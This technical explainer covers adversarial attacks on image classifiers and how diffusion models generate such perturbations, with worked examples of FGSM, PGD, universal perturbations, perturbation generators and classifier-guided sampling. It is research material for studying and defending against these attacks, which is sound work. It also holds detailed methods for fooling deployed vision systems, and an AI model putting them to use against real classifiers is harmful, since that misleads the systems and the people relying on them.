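# Diffusion models as generators of adversarial perturbations: instance-specific and instance-agnostic attacks

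## Background on adversarial images and diffusion models

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the original content. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove random noise from images. It produces new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. An attacker needs changes that people will overlook, and a diffusion model can help produce them because it has learned what ordinary images look like.

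### The attacker's problem

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier. Training lowers a loss $L(f(x), y)$, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker wants the opposite. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write the attack as a search for the highest loss among all images close to the original:

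$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The difference $x' - x$ is the perturbation. Its norm $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual perturbation budget in this literature, 16/255, lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 16, about 6% of the full range, so a red value of 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by the full amount at once. The result must still be a valid image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, so a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

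The budget is a rough proxy for what people notice. In an early demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value by about one level out of 255 (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*), so a budget of sixteen levels is generous. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* but called for fuller measures of perceptual similarity. Some attacks drop the limit and aim for unrestricted adversarial examples, which must still look natural.

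An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a target class $c$ in advance and minimises $L(f(x'), c)$ instead. This is much harder because only one label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on ImageNet, the standard photograph collection in this field, can succeed with any of 999 of the 1,000 labels. Wang and colleagues run their untargeted attacks for 10 steps per image and their targeted attacks for 300.

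### What the attacker can see

The victim is the classifier under attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a full copy of the victim, including its weights, and can compute any gradient. In a query attack, the attacker can only send images to the victim and see its outputs, which may be probabilities or just the winning label. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no contact with the victim, so they build the adversarial example on a surrogate, a classifier they do have, and rely on the victim making the same mistake. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls the victim the "target model", as many papers do, but this term is easy to confuse with the target class.

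Papers also measure success differently. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all adversarial examples that the victim gets wrong. Gu and colleagues define a "fooling rate" as the same share, but only among examples that fooled the surrogate. Suppose 50 of 100 adversarial examples fool the surrogate, and 25 of those and no others fool the victim. The attack success rate is then 25% and the fooling rate is 50%.

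### Signed-gradient attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes this gradient efficiently. The attack changes the image and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of training. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value changes by the full budget.

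A two-pixel image with grey values of 120 and 100 illustrates how FGSM works. The classifier computes four times the first value minus three times the second, and answers "cat" if the total is above 150 and "dog" otherwise. The total here is 180, so the answer is "cat". To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the total by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. With a budget of 16 levels per pixel, FGSM changes the values to 104 and 116, which lowers the total to 68 and changes the answer to "dog". The drop of 112 equals the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 16 × (4 + 3). This is the largest drop possible within the budget, since FGSM is exact for a linear classifier.

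Linearity also explains why such small perturbations can change a model's output so much. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because its contributions to the output mostly cancel. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon$ set to a quarter of the pixel range.

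Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes it after each of many small steps:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{k}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255, which add up to the budget. On the two-pixel image, each step lowers the total by 11.2, so the label flips at the third step. The tenth step gives the same pixel values, 104 and 116, and the projection would undo an eleventh.

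PGD usually starts from a random point within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 such points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do significantly better. Their evidence comes from small images (handwritten digits and 32-by-32 photographs), and the conjecture concerns attackers who can compute the victim model's gradients.

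A near-perfect white-box success rate is a poor guide to how well an attack transfers. Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues found that FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and the iterated version on 99.6%. But FGSM transferred better than the iterated version, with success rates of 54.6% against 36.5% on VGG-16 and 11.9% against 7.5% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. The extra steps probably overfit to the surrogate by exploiting peculiarities that other networks do not share. Adding momentum, a running average of past gradients, to the iterated version raised its success rate on VGG-16 to 57.9% and kept it near-perfect on ResNet-50, at 99.9%.

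FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each image. Other attacks either add one fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, to all images or use a perturbation generator, a network trained to output a perturbation for each image it receives.

### Adding noise and learning to predict it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the formulation on which much later work rests. It begins with a process that ruins images. At each of 1,000 steps the process shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. The sum of many Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, so there is no need to go through the steps one by one. A single formula gives the noisy image at any time $t$:

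$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; n$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $n$ is standard Gaussian noise drawn independently for every pixel value, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Step $t$ adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1 - \beta_s$ over steps $s = 1$ to $t$. Ho and colleagues increase $\beta_t$ from 0.0001 to 0.02, which leaves less than 1% of the original image's amplitude at the last step.

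Three differences in convention cause confusion. Most papers write the noise as epsilon, which also stands for the perturbation budget, so this section uses $n$ for the noise. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) uses $\alpha_t$ for what Ho and colleagues call $\bar\alpha_t$, as *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) notes. Ho and colleagues also scale pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the 0-to-1 scale on which attackers state their budgets, so a budget of 16/255 becomes 32/255 inside such a model.

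The noising process is fixed, and the only learned part is a network $n_\theta(x_t, t)$ that predicts the noise in a noisy image $x_t$ at time $t$. Each training step draws an image, a time and some noise, mixes them using the noising formula, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $\| n - n_\theta(x_t, t) \|^2$. This basic version uses no labels and no classifier.

A prediction of the noise is at the same time a prediction of the picture underneath. Solving the noising formula for $x_0$, with the predicted noise in place of the true one, gives the clean estimate:

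$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; n_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

For a pixel with a clean value of 0.5 at a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64 (around step 200 of 1,000), the clean value is scaled by $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ and the noise by $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. If the noise drawn for this pixel is −1, its noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network predicts the noise as −0.9, the clean estimate is (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425, slightly below the true 0.5. Late in the noising process, when hardly any signal is left, many different images could have produced the same $x_t$. Their average minimizes the expected squared error, so the clean estimate is blurry.

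### One denoising step

If the clean estimate is available at once, it may seem odd to proceed in steps. But from heavy noise it is only that blur. A sampler therefore uses it to take a short step towards a less noisy image, then asks the network again. Song, Meng and Ermon write the step from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$ as a sum of three parts:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\; \hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_s - \sigma^2}\; n_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma z$$

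The first part is the clean estimate, scaled down for time $s$. The second puts back some of the noise the network just predicted. The third adds new random noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma$. If $\sigma = 0$ and $\bar\alpha_s = 0.9216$, then $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s} = 0.96$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s} = 0.28$, so the example pixel moves from −0.2 to 0.96 × 0.425 − 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.156. The network then receives this cleaner image and makes a better prediction, and the step repeats until time zero.

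One particular positive value of $\sigma$ gives the sampler of Ho and colleagues, which is stochastic, so two runs from the same starting noise produce different images. Setting $\sigma$ to zero gives the deterministic sampler DDIM, in which the starting noise determines the final image. Both samplers use the same trained network.

The choice between deterministic and stochastic sampling affects computing time as well as repeatability, since every step needs a full pass through the network. Song, Meng and Ermon report that the 1,000-step sampler takes around 20 hours to generate 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels on one graphics card, while a single-pass generator takes less than a minute. Deterministic sampling loses far less quality when steps are skipped. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when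 lower. At 10 steps, the deterministic sampler scored 13.36 and the stochastic one 41.07. At 1,000 steps, they scored 4.04 and 4.73, and a noisier stochastic variant scored best, at 3.17.

### The score function, and a warning about the word "score"

The noise prediction has a second reading. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability density of noisy images at time $t$. Its score function is $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable. For one known clean image the density of $x_t$ is a Gaussian bell, and the gradient of its logarithm works out as $-n / \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}$. The network predicts the average of $n$ over all the clean images that might lie behind $x_t$, and averaging the gradient in the same way gives the score of the whole distribution:

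$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{n_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}$$

A network trained only to predict noise also learns the score, up to a known factor. Like the gradient in FGSM, the score has one entry per pixel value, but it points towards more typical images and contains no information about any classifier's labels. Because the two have the same shape, they can be added together. Guidance relies on this to add a term at each denoising step that pushes the image towards a condition.

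Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, call diffusion models "score-based generative models" for this reason. Wang and colleagues, as is customary in research on attacks, call a query attack "score-based" if it uses the victim model's numerical outputs. The two uses are unrelated, and a score-based attack need not involve a diffusion model.

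### Velocity and inversion

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues let the steps become infinitely small, which turns sampling into the solution of a differential equation. For the noising process of Ho and colleagues, the deterministic path obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x, t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[\,x + \nabla_x \log p_t(x)\,\big]$$

and $v$ is the velocity function, the direction and speed at which an image moves along its path. Time runs from clean image to noise, so a sampler follows the path backwards, in small steps $x_{t-\delta} = x_t - \delta\, v(x_t, t)$. The stochastic sampler has an equation of its own, with twice the weight on the score and fresh noise throughout. At every moment the two produce the same distribution of images, provided the score is accurate.

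A network can also learn the velocity directly. In the simplest case, the path from image to noise is a straight line, $x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,n$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The velocity along it is $n - x_0$, and the clean estimate becomes $x_t - t\,v(x_t, t)$. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains that this approach, called flow matching, allows paths that no standard noising process would produce. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats noise prediction, scores and flows as descriptions of the same time-varying velocity field, which carries noise to data.

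A deterministic sampler can also be run backwards, from a real photograph to the noisy state from which it would reproduce that photograph. This is called inversion, and it lets someone edit an existing picture with a model built to generate new ones. Inversion is only approximate because the sampler follows a curved path in finite steps. Song, Meng and Ermon inverted and then regenerated 32-by-32-pixel test photographs, and on a 0-to-1 pixel scale the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. The square roots of these figures correspond to typical errors of about 30, 8 and 3 on a 0-to-255 scale. With 10 steps, inversion and regeneration alone therefore change a typical pixel value by more than the usual perturbation budget.

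### Working in a compressed space

Running diffusion models on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cite 150 to 1,000 days of graphics-card time to train the strongest models that work on pixels. To reduce the computation, they compress each image before applying diffusion. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a smaller array $z$, its latent, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an image. With a downsampling factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The diffusion model works on latents with the same noising formula and squared-error loss, and one pass through the decoder at the end returns pixels. A text prompt can steer the process through cross-attention layers, which feed an encoding of the words into the denoising network.

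The compression permanently discards detail. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the autoencoder's reconstruction quality sets an upper bound on the quality of the diffusion model's images. Rombach and colleagues designed their autoencoder to discard only detail that people cannot see, but people can hardly see a perturbation of a few pixel levels either, so part of it may well be lost. A change of a given size in $z$ also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in pixels, so an attack with a limit on pixel changes has to decode the image before measuring them.

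## What instance-specific and instance-agnostic mean

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) defines an instance-specific attack as one that iteratively optimises a perturbation for a single input. It defines an instance-agnostic attack as one that learns either a universal perturbation or a function that finds perturbations across a whole data distribution. PGD is instance-specific because it starts afresh with every image. In an instance-agnostic attack, the attacker computes the universal perturbation or trains the generator beforehand, then applies it unchanged to new images. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two terms, as does *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a diffusion-based attack.

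### The two objectives

An instance-specific attack solves the attacker's maximisation problem from the background section, written here in terms of the perturbation $r = x' - x$:

$$r^*(x) = \arg\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x + r), y)$$

The unknown is the perturbation itself, and each new image poses a new problem.

An instance-agnostic attack has one objective for a whole dataset. Yang and colleagues train a generator $G$ with weights $\theta$ for targeted attacks by solving

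$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\big[\, L\big(f(x + G_\theta(x, c)),\, c\big) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G_\theta(x, c)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images $x$ and target classes $c$, and $f$ is a surrogate model whose weights stay fixed. The formula doesn't use the correct label $y$, so the training images need no labels. After training, the attacker freezes $\theta$ and can attack a new image with one pass through $G$. For an untargeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the average of $L(f(x + G_\theta(x)), y)$.

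A universal perturbation $v$ is the special case in which $G$ returns the same pattern for every image. This puts the three options in order:

$$\max_{v}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x+v), y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x+G_\theta(x)), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{r} L(f(x+r), y)\Big]$$

All the perturbations here stay within the budget. The left inequality holds if the generator can output any constant pattern. The right one always holds, because a per-image search could have chosen any perturbation the generator returns for that image. No method here can therefore beat a perfect per-image search on $f$. But real searches are imperfect, and the ordering doesn't carry over to other classifiers, which are the targets in a transfer attack.

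### Three questions behind the two terms

The terms "instance-specific" and "instance-agnostic" conflate three things that can vary separately: what the attacker fits, whether the perturbation differs from image to image, and what the attacker must consult at attack time.

These terms are hard to apply to generators. The attacker fits one set of weights for all images, so the attack is instance-agnostic, but the network takes each image as input and returns a different perturbation for it. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) divide perturbations into "universal" and "image-dependent", which groups generators that read the image with PGD. Naseer and colleagues (2019) put these generators in the opposite category from PGD. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) treat instance-specific, universal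 and generative perturbations as three groups. Yang and colleagues call instance-agnostic attacks "image-independent", although their own generator takes the image as input.

Poursaeed and colleagues also show that the two cases differ little in practice. They train the same kind of generator network for both, and only the input determines whether the perturbation varies. A fixed random pattern yields a universal perturbation, while a photograph yields a perturbation for that photograph.

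At attack time, PGD needs a gradient at every step, from the victim or a surrogate. A query attack needs only the victim's outputs, but it needs new ones for each image. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) ran one such attack, SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the victim's outputs on many slightly altered copies of the image. They used up to 100 rounds per image and between 256 and 2,048 samples per round. At every setting, the attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. SPSA uses no exact gradients, but it is still instance-specific because it runs a new search for every image.

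Chen and colleagues argue that earlier diffusion attacks are not instance-agnostic because they rely on iterative optimisation with the victim's gradients. The iterative optimisation for each image makes these attacks instance-specific. If they used queries instead of gradients, the attacker would need different knowledge of the victim, but the attacks would still be instance-specific.

An attacker who has a universal perturbation or a trained generator does not need to query a classifier during the attack. Poursaeed and colleagues point out that the attacker can discard the classifier once training is over. The attack still depends on information about a classifier, which was encoded in the perturbation or the generator's weights during fitting.

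How the attacker fits the parameters is also a separate matter. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* uses a classifier's gradients in training, while *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) finds universal perturbations by evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the candidates that work best. Neither attack needs gradients once the fitting is done.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) notes that a universal perturbation works without access to the image under attack, whereas an individual one requires the exact input. A generator also needs the image, so someone who could overlay a pattern on a camera's feed but couldn't see the feed could use a universal perturbation but not a generator.

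### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image is a single number, and a classifier labels it "outer" if its absolute value exceeds 0.8 and "inner" otherwise. There are two images, 1 and −1, both labeled "outer", and a perturbation can change an image by at most 0.3.

A per-image search flips both labels by moving 1 down to 0.7 and −1 up to −0.7. An attacker with access to the gradient immediately knows which way to move each point. An attacker who can only query the model could try 1.3, get the answer "outer", then try 0.7 and get "inner".

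A universal perturbation $v$ can flip only one of the two inputs, 1 and −1. Lowering 1 to 0.8 or below requires $v \le -0.2$, while raising −1 to −0.8 or above requires $v \ge 0.2$. No $v$ satisfies both conditions, so the best possible success rate is 50%.

The generator $G(x) = -0.3\,\text{sign}(x)$ returns −0.3 for the image 1 and 0.3 for the image −1, so both labels flip. Computing each shift requires only the sign of the input, with no gradients or queries. The formula still depends on a fact about the classifier, that "inner" lies towards zero. FGSM would compute the same two shifts by differentiating the classifier's loss at each image.

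The generator also works on images that weren't used to design it. It moves 0.9 to 0.6 and −1.05 to −0.75, which changes both labels. It fails on 1.2, as would any other attack with this budget.

### Universal perturbations

The example makes universal perturbations look hopeless, and one might expect real photographs, which have far more values, to be worse. They are not. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked for a pattern $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

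$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat{k}(x + v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \eta$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the classifier's label for $x$, $\xi$ is the budget, and $\eta$ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. The norm can be the largest change to any pixel value or another measure of size, such as Euclidean length.

Their algorithm starts with the pattern $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image across the decision boundary, adds that change to $v$, and shrinks the result back into the budget. It repeats the pass until $v$ changes the label of enough images. Each update solves a per-image problem, so fitting this instance-agnostic attack involves running a long series of instance-specific ones.

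With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on which of six classifiers was attacked. This measure, the fooling ratio, counts every changed label, even if the original label was wrong. The patterns did about as well on the validation images as on the images used to fit them. A pattern fitted to only 500 training images, one for every two classes, still changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation images.

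One pattern works on many photographs partly because different images share directions that lead across the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction of the shortest route across the boundary for many images. These directions are opposite in the one-dimensional example, but in a real network they overlap heavily, and a small number of shared directions accounts for most of them. A random perturbation built only from the 100 most important shared directions fooled nearly 38% of new images, against about 10% for a fully random one of the same length. The fitted pattern fooled 85% at that length, so the choice among the shared directions also matters a great deal. The patterns also tended to push images into a few dominant labels, which may occupy large regions of the space of images.

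Later work mostly drops the image-by-image construction and directly maximises the average loss over the training images, as on the left of the chain of inequalities above. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, make the problem harder on purpose. Their method, DM-UAP, solves

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{w_i^*}(x_i^* + v),\, y_i\big), \qquad (w_i^*, x_i^*) = \arg\min_{w',\,x'} L\big(f_{w'}(x'), y_i\big)$$

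where $w'$ must stay near the classifier's original weights and $x'$ near the original image. For each batch of images, the method first adjusts the weights for ten steps so that the classifier becomes more confident in its original labels. It then adjusts the images for ten steps with the same aim. Only then does it update the pattern to raise the loss. The permitted adjustments grow over the course of training. A pattern that still succeeds against these strengthened combinations should depend less on the details of one network or one set of photographs.

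At a budget of 10/255, DM-UAP reached an average fooling ratio of 95.9% over five classifiers when the classifier under attack was the one used for fitting. The 2016 method reached 82.5%, and SGA, the best earlier method, reached 95.0%. The gains are larger when data is scarce. With 500 training images, DM-UAP beat SGA by 12.1 percentage points, averaged over every pairing of the five classifiers. DM-UAP's extra steps all occur during fitting, so the attack itself still takes one addition per pixel value.

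This progress reduces the apparent advantage of adapting the perturbation to each image. On VGG-16 with the same budget, Naseer and colleagues (2019) compared the 2016 universal perturbation, at 78.3%, with their own generator, at 99.75%. DM-UAP reaches 98.4% on that network with a fixed pattern, so most of the apparent advantage came from comparing a well-trained generator with an early universal method. DM-UAP trails the generator by more on ResNet-152, at 92.9% against 99.0%.

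The evidence on transfer is less clear. In Naseer and colleagues' comparison of transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, the universal perturbation had the higher fooling ratio, 63.4% against 52.6%. But they took the 63.4% from the 2016 paper, and Zhang and colleagues report only 31.3% for the same method and networks. Because those two figures differ so much, the comparison doesn't show that fixed patterns transfer better.

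Some universal perturbations can be made without a dataset. *LymphNode* (2026), which locks a neural network against unauthorised use by means of a perturbation, lists DM-UAP and SGA among the highly effective recent methods but uses a data-free one. This is because the aim is to disable one known network with little set-up, so transfer to unknown networks has no value.

### Amortisation

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses "amortized" for methods that train a model to predict the solutions to many similar optimisation problems instead of solving each one from scratch. Here, each image poses one such problem, and the generator predicts the solution. *GAP++* (2020) likewise explains that researchers use generator networks to approximate the best perturbation because optimisation is slow and handles one instance at a time.

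If training a generator takes time $T$, a per-image search takes $a$ and a pass through the generator takes $b$, the generator takes less time overall once the number of images exceeds $T/(a-b)$. For example, if training takes ten hours, a search two seconds and a pass 0.02 seconds, the generator saves time after about 18,200 images. Zhang and colleagues reason in the same way when they call DM-UAP's fitting time of nearly two and a half hours negligible, since the attacker can reuse the finished pattern indefinitely.

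Amos distinguishes fully amortised models, which no longer access the objective after training, from semi-amortised ones, which still do. A generator used alone is fully amortised. If the attacker follows it with a few steps of PGD on each image, the attack becomes semi-amortised. Neither "instance-specific" nor "instance-agnostic" describes this hybrid well, but we can still answer the three questions about it. The attacker fits shared weights and then adjusts each perturbation, the perturbations differ from image to image, and the attack needs gradients.

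There are also two ways to train the predictor. Objective-based training lowers the loss of the original problem, as Yang and colleagues do with the surrogate's loss. Regression-based training first solves many problems by a conventional method, then trains the predictor to reproduce the solutions. This needs no classifier while the predictor trains, but it has difficulty when a problem has several good solutions. If two opposite perturbations both fool the classifier, a predictor trained to minimise squared error learns their average, which is zero.

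The price of amortisation is accuracy on individual images. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which studies a different kind of image model, introduces the "amortization gap" for the loss that comes from sharing parameters across a training set instead of optimising for each example. For an untargeted attack the gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{r} L(f(x+r), y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x+G_\theta(x)), y)\big]$$

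The chain of inequalities guarantees that it is never negative.

The one-dimensional generator has such a gap as soon as "inner" images appear. It moves 0.7 to 0.4, which is still "inner", while a per-image search would add 0.3 and reach 1.0, which is "outer". A generator that handled both classes would have to switch from pushing outwards to pushing inwards exactly at 0.8, and networks approximate sudden jumps poorly. The reasons Amos gives for failure include this one, that the best solution may not vary smoothly with the input, and that the range of inputs may be too wide. He adds that fully amortised models tend to work best when the solution has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, far fewer than the perturbation of an ImageNet photograph has.

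Dong and colleagues measured something close to this gap. They modelled perturbations as random draws from a distribution around each image, and fitted that distribution either separately for each image or with a generator that predicts it. They limited perturbations to 8/255 and trained a new generator for each classifier. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy fell to 0.00% with the per-image version and 9.24% with the generator. On four classifiers trained to resist attacks, accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points higher with the generator than with the per-image version.

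Dong and colleagues suspect that the generator lacks the capacity to find the right perturbation for every input. That alone doesn't explain why the gap nearly vanishes on robust classifiers. A plausible reason is that robust training smooths the loss around each image, which would make the best perturbation easier to predict. These are white-box results on small images, and a generator may still transfer better to other models than a per-image search, even if only the search fools the surrogate on every image.

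The table places the main kinds of attack on the three questions.

| Attack | What the attacker fits | Does the perturbation differ between images? | What the attacker consults at attack time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image optimisation, such as PGD | One perturbation for each image | Yes | Gradients of the victim or a surrogate |
| Query search, such as SPSA | One perturbation for each image | Yes | The victim's answers |
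| Universal perturbation, such as DM-UAP | One pattern for all images | No | Nothing |
| Perturbation generator | Network weights shared by all images | Yes | Nothing except the image itself |

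## Steering a diffusion model's sampling with a classifier's gradient

The most direct way to attack with a diffusion model needs no new training. The attacker runs a trained diffusion model as usual, but at each denoising step also shifts the image towards one that the victim classifier will mislabel. The shift is computed from the victim's gradient, or a surrogate's, at the current image, which makes these attacks instance-specific.

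### Adding a classifier's gradient to the score

A diffusion model's score function points towards more typical images. Suppose the attacker wants typical images that the victim assigns to the target class $c$. Bayes' rule gives their density:

$$p_t(x_t \mid c) = \frac{p_t(x_t)\; p_t(c \mid x_t)}{p(c)}$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The term $p(c)$ is the same for every image, so it drops out of the gradient:

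$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid c) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(c \mid x_t)$$

The score of images labelled $c$ is thus the ordinary score plus the gradient of the classifier's log probability. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced this sum in 2021 as classifier guidance, a way to generate images of a chosen class. An attacker uses the same sum to generate an image that the classifier labels $c$ but that doesn't show $c$.

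Something must therefore hold the picture to its correct class $y$. Several attacks use classifier-free guidance, which needs a diffusion network that can take a label as an extra input. The sampler asks the network for the noise twice, once with the label and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde n = n_\theta(x_t) + w\,\big[\,n_\theta(x_t, y) - n_\theta(x_t)\,\big]$$

If the network predicts 0.2 without the label and 0.3 with it, a weight $w$ of 3 gives 0.5. Up to a factor, the difference between the two predictions is the gradient of an implicit classifier's log probability of $y$, so steering toward $y$ requires no separate classifier. The attack then follows the score for class $y$ plus $s\,\nabla \log p_f(c \mid x_t)$, where $p_f$ is the victim's probability and $s$ scales the gradient.

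Setting $s$ to 1 follows Bayes' rule. A larger value amounts to raising the victim's probability for $c$ to the power $s$, which favours images that the victim labels $c$ with high confidence. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) points out that scaled guidance no longer matches the densities that the noising process would produce, so the usual guarantee about what the sampler converges to does not hold. People use large scales anyway because the samples often look better.

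### How the push moves one denoising step

In the stochastic sampler, each step draws the next image from a Gaussian with some mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, derive the effect of the extra term on this draw. Near $\mu$, the victim's log probability is roughly a straight line with slope $g$. Multiplying the Gaussian by the victim's probability to the power $s$ adds $s\,g\,(x-\mu)$ to the exponent, and completing the square gives

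$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + s\,g\,(x-\mu) = -\frac{\big(x-(\mu + s\,\sigma^2 g)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

This is another Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of $\mu + s\,\sigma^2 g$. For a pixel with mean 0.40, variance 0.01, gradient 5 and scale 2, the new mean is 0.40 + 2 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.50. The shift of 0.10 equals the standard deviation, so it is as large as a typical random fluctuation in that step. At a later step with a variance of 0.0001, the same gradient and scale would shift the mean by only 0.001.

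The deterministic sampler has no variance to multiply the gradient by, so the gradient adjusts the predicted noise instead. Adding $s\,g$ to the score means subtracting $s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g$ from the noise prediction. The pixel from the background section has a noisy value of −0.2 and a predicted noise of −0.9 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$. A gradient of 0.1 at scale 1 changes the predicted noise to −0.96 and raises the clean estimate from 0.425 to 0.47.

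### The trouble with noisy inputs

The derivation assumes that the victim gives sensible probabilities for $x_t$, but $x_t$ is mostly noise for much of the run, and ordinary classifiers are trained on clean photographs. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier on noisy images, but this doesn't help an attacker much because a retrained classifier is no longer the victim. Dai and colleagues feed the noisy image to the victim anyway and concede that the guidance is ineffective in the early steps.

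Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, start from what the attacker actually cares about, which is the label of the finished image. The right quantity is the probability of $c$ averaged over every clean image that might lie behind $x_t$:

$$p\big(f(x_0) = c \mid x_t\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \mid x_t}\big[\,p_f(c \mid x_0)\,\big] \approx p_f\big(c \mid \hat{x}_0(x_t)\big)$$

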